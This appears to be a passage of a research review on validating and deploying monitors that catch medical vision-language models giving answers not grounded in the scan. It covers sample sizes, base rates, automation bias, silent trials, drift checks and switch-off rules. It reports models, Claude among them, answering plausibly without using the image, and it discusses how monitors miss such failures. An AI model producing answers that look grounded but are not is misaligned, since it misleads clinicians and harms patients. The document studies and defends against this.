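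The classifiers' own thresholds also transferred badly. DenseNet-121 found 42.4% of edema cases at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford (about 1 of 121). It still usually ranked patients with edema above those without (AUROC above 0.82), so the problem was the threshold.

Two of these lessons should carry over to monitors for VLMs. A good AUROC at a new site doesn't mean the old threshold still works there, and a combination of signals fitted at one hospital can do harm at another. Both problems come from differences in patients, scanners and labels, which also affect VLMs.

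The margin's success carries over only to detecting errors. These classifiers received no questions, so question wording couldn't affect their margins, and the study didn't swap images to find ungrounded decisions.

Differences in labelling also complicate comparisons between sites. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images. Some of the apparent false positives at NIH were probably real findings missing from the labels. A hospital that tests a monitor at other sites should label the answers the same way at every site, or it may mistake a difference in labelling for a difference in performance.

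### How many cases a test needs

If a monitor misses none of n ungrounded answers, its true miss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A hospital therefore needs 299 ungrounded answers to show that the miss rate is below 1%. It needs 473 if the monitor misses one, and 628 if it misses two.

Those counts include only ungrounded answers. To find 300, the hospital would have to label about 3,000 answers if 10% of the model's answers are ungrounded, or about 15,000 if 2% are. MedVIGIL is far too small for this. Even if a monitor caught all 21 of Claude's silent failures on the most urgent findings, its true miss rate there could be as high as 13%.

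No monitor tested so far comes close to catching every ungrounded answer, so most hospitals will want a reasonably precise estimate of the miss rate. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 ungrounded answers has a sensitivity between about 71% and 87%. Narrowing that range to about 5 percentage points either way takes around 250 ungrounded answers.

These figures assume that every answer is independent. Ten questions about one radiograph aren't ten independent cases, because a poor image or an unusual patient can affect all of them. Chapagai and colleagues therefore resampled whole patients, not single decisions, when they calculated their intervals. A hospital should do the same. It should also exclude all of a patient's images from the test if it used any of them to set the threshold.

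### Few flags are right when failures are rare

The share of flags that are right also depends on how common ungrounded answers are. The table applies a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity (the share of grounded answers the monitor accepts) of 90% to 1,000 answers:

| Ungrounded answers | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Ungrounded among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
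| 500 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 89% | 18% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% | 0.5% |

A test set usually resembles the first row of the table, because researchers include many failures to measure the miss rate. If the clinic resembles the last row, the monitor's flags will be correct 14% of the time in use, down from 89% in testing. Clinicians may stop reading the flags if six in seven are false.

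At that rate, raising sensitivity to 100% would catch all 20 ungrounded answers but increase the share of correct flags only from 14% to 17%. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the monitor would need a specificity of about 98.4%, or 16 false alarms among 980 grounded answers.

The hospital therefore needs to estimate how often its VLM gives ungrounded answers to the hospital's own questions. It can do this by using image swaps to label a random sample of routine cases. A benchmark can't supply this estimate because its designers chose the mix of questions.

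### Results for each group

An overall result can hide groups of patients for whom the monitor doesn't work, and can even create an effect that isn't there. In Hanoi, the saliency signal had an AUROC of 0.618 for DenseNet-121 across all findings. When Chapagai and colleagues tested each finding separately, the median AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance. Much of the overall figure came from differences between findings in how often the classifier was wrong and how concentrated its heatmaps were. A hospital that used the signal for a single finding would have gained almost nothing.

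Test results need to be separated by view because the portable machines common in intensive care usually take radiographs from front to back. Of the Stanford radiographs with a recorded view, 83.7% were front to back. All the Hanoi radiographs were taken from back to front, so a test on those images alone might reveal little about how a monitor works for intensive-care patients. Results also need to be separated by scanner, since a new machine can change the contrast of every image, and by age and sex, since a model may guess from the patient description in the prompt.

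Testing every combination of finding, view, scanner and patient group is impractical. With 13 findings and two each of the other factors, there are 104 combinations, and testing each on 300 ungrounded answers would require 31,200. A hospital can instead report results for each factor separately, plus a few combinations chosen in advance because a miss there would do the most harm, such as pneumothorax on portable radiographs. It should give the number of ungrounded answers beside every percentage, because a monitor that misses none of ten in a group could still have a true miss rate as high as 26% there.

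## What clinical deployment would require

A monitor that passes its tests at other hospitals may still not help patients. Its benefit depends on what a radiology department does with each flagged answer and how carefully its radiologists read the unflagged ones.

### What to do with a flagged answer

Suppose a VLM drafts answers about 1,000 chest radiographs and 100 of those answers are ungrounded. A monitor flags 80 of them, plus 90 grounded ones. The department can withhold the 170 flagged answers, send those cases to a radiologist who hasn't seen the answer, or show the answers with a warning.

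Withholding the model's output does little harm if a radiologist was going to read the scan anyway, because the department loses only the time the draft would have saved. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read 758 chest radiographs. Drafts from a generative model called AIRead saved them an average of 14 seconds per image. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would save 3.9 hours, and withholding 170 of them would reduce that saving by 40 minutes. Withholding does more harm if an emergency doctor asked the model a question at night, because the doctor would get no answer until a radiologist was free.

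Sending the case to a second radiologist takes more time. If each extra reading takes a minute, 170 of them add up to 2.8 hours, or nearly three quarters of the time saved. But the department gets an opinion that the VLM's answer can't have influenced.

A warning adds almost no work, but it helps only if the radiologist acts on it. Knowable Magazine reports that physicians override about half of the warnings from electronic record systems, such as those about drug interactions. If radiologists dismissed half of a monitor's warnings, regardless of whether they were correct, a monitor that flags 80% of ungrounded answers would in effect catch 40%. Physicians are right to override many drug warnings, and radiologists would also be right to override just over half of this monitor's flags.

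A radiologist who has read a wrong answer may also find it hard to disregard. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of these ratings were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops overstate the harm because they compare wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice.

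Labelling the answer as AI-generated probably isn't enough warning. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes another experiment, in which Gaube and colleagues gave readers advice written by people but labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. This is compatible with the mammography results, because a reader can undervalue advice overall and still follow it too often when it is wrong. The finding gives departments a reason to prefer the blind reading when a mistake would be serious and the extra time is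 available.

None of these experiments included a warning about grounding, but a recent one could be adapted to include it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with AI advice, then with advice and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Replacing the heatmaps with a monitor's warnings would show whether the warnings help readers reject wrong answers, and how often they lead readers to reject right ones. Varying the order of the sessions between readers would be better, because improvement from practice could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the warnings.

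### What an unflagged answer does to vigilance

A monitor can also do harm if radiologists assume that the answers it doesn't flag are safe.

The closest evidence comes from a 2026 study in *Radiology* that compared readings of 60 mammograms with and without AI (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This is stronger evidence of harm than the 2023 experiment because it includes unaided reading. But the AI was wrong on nearly half the cases, far more than a hospital would accept, and readers may behave differently when errors are rare.

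How much vigilance a department can afford to lose depends on how many errors the monitor catches. Let s be the share of wrong answers the monitor flags, c₀ the share that radiologists catch without a monitor, and c₁ the share of unflagged wrong answers that they catch with one. If radiologists correct every flagged error, the monitor reduces the number of errors in signed reports only when

(1 − s)(1 − c₁) < 1 − c₀

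Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, 30 of them ungrounded and 70 grounded. The monitor flags 80% of the ungrounded errors and 10% of the grounded ones, so it flags 24 + 7 = 31 errors and leaves 69 unflagged. Without the monitor, radiologists catch 60% of errors.

| | Share of unflagged errors caught | Errors in signed reports |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 60% | 40 |
| Monitor, vigilance unchanged | 60% | 28 |
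| Monitor, break-even point | 42% | 40 |
| Monitor, vigilance down 32 points | 28% | 50 |

The last row uses the drop from the mammography study. With a drop that large, a monitor that works exactly as designed would leave more errors in the reports than having no monitor. The drop may be smaller in practice, because a missing flag doesn't indicate whether there is a cancer, whereas the mammography AI had in effect called the breast normal. Nobody seems to have measured the drop for this kind of monitor.

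A department can reduce the risk that radiologists will check unflagged answers less carefully by not displaying a green tick or the word "verified" beside those answers. It can also send a small random sample of unflagged cases for blind reading, which would show whether radiologists are catching fewer errors than before.

These effects probably differ between readers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also cites a study of older computer-aided detection software, which raised sensitivity by 0.016 for the weakest readers and lowered it by 0.145 for the six strongest. A department-wide average could hide a similar difference.

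### A silent trial

Before showing the monitor's flags to anyone, a hospital should run a silent trial. The VLM and the monitor process every eligible case during normal work, and the software logs the results without showing them to the treating clinicians. This tests the system on the hospital's real questions, including those with missing histories and badly positioned scans, and reveals delays and failed runs that a laboratory test would miss.

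The hospital then has to find out which logged answers were ungrounded. Swap tests on all of them would be expensive, so it can take random samples from the flagged and accepted answers separately. Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and the hospital tests 300 from each group. If 120 of the flagged sample and 3 of the accepted sample are ungrounded, the estimates for the full log are:

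- caught: 1,000 × 120/300 = 400
- missed: 9,000 × 3/300 = 90
- miss rate: 90 / (400 + 90) = 18%

The weak point is that only 3 ungrounded answers were found in the accepted group. With 95% confidence, the true share of ungrounded answers in that group could be from 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts the miss rate between about 4% and 39%. The hospital should therefore devote most of its testing to accepted answers rather than flagged ones.

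A silent trial can't measure vigilance or the effect of a warning, because no radiologist sees the output.

### A prospective study

The next step is a study that follows new patients and compares care with and without the monitor. Both groups should use the same VLM, so that any difference comes from the monitor.

The study should randomize radiologists or whole departments, rather than individual cases, to have the monitor on or off. If the monitor is switched on and off from case to case, a radiologist who gets used to seeing flags may relax whenever there isn't one, including on cases where the monitor is off.

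Assigning radiologists, rather than individual cases, to study groups makes the study larger, because errors in one radiologist's cases tend to be correlated. Suppose 5% of signed reports contain a serious error and the monitor is expected to lower this to 4%. If cases were independent, the study would need about 6,700 reports per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The usual correction for correlated cases multiplies this number by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of cases per radiologist and ρ is the correlation between errors in one radiologist's cases. With 200 cases per radiologist and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is about 5, so each group needs roughly 33,500 reports.

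Researchers should name the outcomes before the study starts. Otherwise they could report only those that happened to improve. The main outcome could be the rate of serious errors in signed reports, as judged by radiologists who don't know which group a report came from. Others should include reading time, delay in urgent cases, errors in unflagged answers and the share of flags that radiologists override.

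No silent trial or prospective study of a grounding monitor seems to have been published. The largest published figures on VLMs in radiology come from a company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, in *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*. By 22 October 2026, its models had drafted reports on nearly 8 million examinations for radiologists under a research protocol, at more than 37,000 a day. At that rate, collecting the reports for the study above would take about two days, but expert review of them would take far longer.

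The company's results also show why the design matters. It found that radiologists were 27% more efficient on CT and 31% on X-rays, but it compared them with their own earlier performance and included only those who had read at least 50 AI-drafted exams. Radiologists who disliked the drafts may have stopped before reaching 50. In a separate comparison of drafts with older reports, expert panels reviewed only cases in which the draft or the original report mentioned a finding, so they would not have seen findings that both missed.

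Still, these results are some evidence that the models use the images, because a model would struggle to achieve them from the clinical text alone. The drafts for 100,000 chest X-rays contained confirmed findings that radiologists had missed, 43.4% more on average across ten conditions, and the experts rated 91.2% of the drafts free of errors. But the figures don't show which drafts were grounded in the images.

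Mosaic Clinical Technologies tracks how often radiologists keep or change drafted findings in order to detect over-reliance. This is sensible, but it doesn't monitor grounding, because a radiologist will rightly keep an ungrounded finding that happens to be correct. If the share of kept findings rises, the drafts may have improved or radiologists may be reading less carefully. Blind readings of a random sample would distinguish between the two.

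### Monitoring the monitor

A monitor can stop working after a successful trial, so the hospital has to keep testing it. The most direct test is to repeat the image swaps every month on a fixed set of cases. Because the cases stay the same, any clear change in the results must come from the software. The test is especially useful with commercial models, which a supplier may update without the hospital noticing.

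The hospital should also track the share of live answers that the monitor flags. If the monitor normally flags 10% of 1,000 answers a week, random variation will usually leave the weekly share between 7.2% and 12.8% (three standard deviations either way). The hospital should investigate any share outside that range. If the stored cases still give their usual results, the likely cause is a change in the patients, the scanners or the questions.

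A monitor's flag rate can stay the same even as its performance gets worse. In the first example, the monitor flagged 80 ungrounded answers and 90 grounded ones. If it later flagged 40 ungrounded answers and 130 grounded ones, the total would still be 170, but the monitor would be catching half as many ungrounded answers.

The hospital needs to repeat the validation whenever the model, prompt or scanner changes. After a model update, the old labels no longer apply, because the new version may ignore scans that the old one used. A new prompt can change the text-only margin for every question. The stored cases all came from the old scanners and can't reveal a problem with a new one, so the hospital needs to label cases from the new one.

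Finally, the hospital needs a rule for switching the system off, written before a problem gives anyone a reason to dispute it. Suppose the stored set includes 300 ungrounded answers and the monitor normally misses 20% of them, or 60. The rule could be to stop if it misses more than 80. A monitor still working normally would exceed this limit in well under 1% of tests, while one whose miss rate had risen to 30% would exceed it in almost 90%. The rule should also name the person who makes the decision, and it should cover the VLM as well as the monitor. If the hospital turns off only the monitor, every ungrounded answer will reach the radiologists, who may still assume the answers are being checked.

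### Which image-reading models have approval

South Korea has approved at least one medical vision-language model. *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved M4CXR as a Class 3 medical device in June 2026. The model drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of normal and abnormal findings. By the end of August, its maker had contracts with two university hospitals, according to *DeepNoid supplies chest X-ray AI 'M4CXR' to Hwasun Chonnam National University Hospital* (Money Today, 2026). The approval covers drafting reports to assist interpretation, a much narrower use than answering any question a doctor might ask about a scan.

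In a retrospective trial at several hospitals, the rate of incorrect diagnoses in M4CXR's drafts was no worse than in radiologists' reports. How much this shows about grounding depends on what the model received. With only a radiograph and a fixed prompt, a model that ignored the image would write the same report for every patient, which would be easy to notice. Even then, a model could add a stock phrase such as "no pneumothorax" without checking the image. If the prompt also contains the patient's history or an earlier report, the model can use that text alone to write a different and plausible draft for each patient. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found that MedGemma changed its answers far less after an image swap when it had the original report.

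Twenty Korean chest radiologists tried two other AI drafting products on a modest set of cases for the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology's 2025 position statement, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*. They reached a positive consensus only for health screening, where they considered the drafts reliable and appropriate to use if a radiologist checked every report. They reached no positive consensus for emergency or intensive care.

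In the United States, several similar products have a breakthrough designation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which speeds up the agency's review but doesn't permit sale. Mosaic's chest X-ray model received the designation in March 2026 and was reportedly the first generative model in radiology to do so (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). In June, Aidoc (2026) announced a designation for its report-drafting software, in a release that lists automation bias among the known risks of such tools. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), released in November, states that the product is investigational and has no clearance. Harrison.ai's software drafts from the patient's history and earlier reports as well as the images, so it would particularly need a test of whether its drafts depend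 on the images.

The FDA has cleared image-reading products for other tasks. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, September 2026) reports the clearance of software that uses a foundation model, a large model trained for many purposes, to detect and locate suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs. The software marks findings but does not answer questions. In Europe, Vara has a certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. This gives AI more autonomy than drafting a report does, but the task is much narrower.

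### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's most relevant document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), covers AI devices from design to use. It is still a draft, as far as the agency's published plans show. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists a description of the device, evidence of its performance, a plan for managing risks, clear labelling of its limitations, and monitoring after sale. In February 2026, the FDA had the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, behind its priority topics.

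A second document deals with updates. A predetermined change control plan describes a manufacturer's planned changes to its model, how it will test them and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The agency issued the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, of which 12 referred to such a plan.

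These plans matter to a hospital that uses a monitor, because an update that improves the VLM's accuracy could also invalidate the monitor's threshold. The hospital should ask the supplier to announce every update in advance and keep the old version available until the swap tests are finished.

### What the EU asks for

In the EU, a VLM for diagnosis already falls under the Medical Device Regulation. It will also fall under the AI Act, because legislators agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices within the Act's high-risk rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. DLA Piper notes that these rules include an assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires a system's design to help the people overseeing it stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

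The high-risk rules don't apply yet. An amending regulation, which Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. The original date for most medical devices was 2 August 2027, a year earlier.

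Neither the FDA's guidance nor the EU rules appear to require specific proof that a model's answers depend on the image. They call for evidence of performance, and a model can perform well on an unbalanced set of questions without using the scan. A reviewer could still request swap tests as part of that evidence, and a manufacturer could volunteer them. South Korea has had a separate guideline for generative AI devices since January 2025. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표* (2025), names biased data, accuracy and ethics as the concerns behind it.

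### How often researchers test for image use

Published evaluations of medical VLMs rarely test whether the model relies on the image. *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases for peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to 25 March 2026 that tested more than a medical VLM's accuracy. Of 516 records screened, 34 studies were included. Only 5 (14.7%) had any control for image reliance, such as removing or replacing the image.

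The most common subject was robustness, meaning how well a model performs on altered inputs, with 14 studies. Calibration and safety had 2 studies each. The review excludes studies that measured only accuracy, so the share of studies with an image control is probably even lower across all research on medical VLMs.

However, the 34 studies don't include 29 preprints that Sadanandan and colleagues tracked separately, and much of the recent work on grounding has appeared as preprints. The search also ended in the month that Asadi and colleagues released their *Mirage* results, so it missed any studies that followed.

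The review proposes MiTEC, an eight-item checklist for authors, journal reviewers and regulators. A checklist could make image controls more common, but the choice of control also matters. A study that only removed the image would count among the 5 with image controls, although that test can label a perfect reader's answers as ungrounded. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier which images it swapped and how it matched them, and repeat the test on its own scans.
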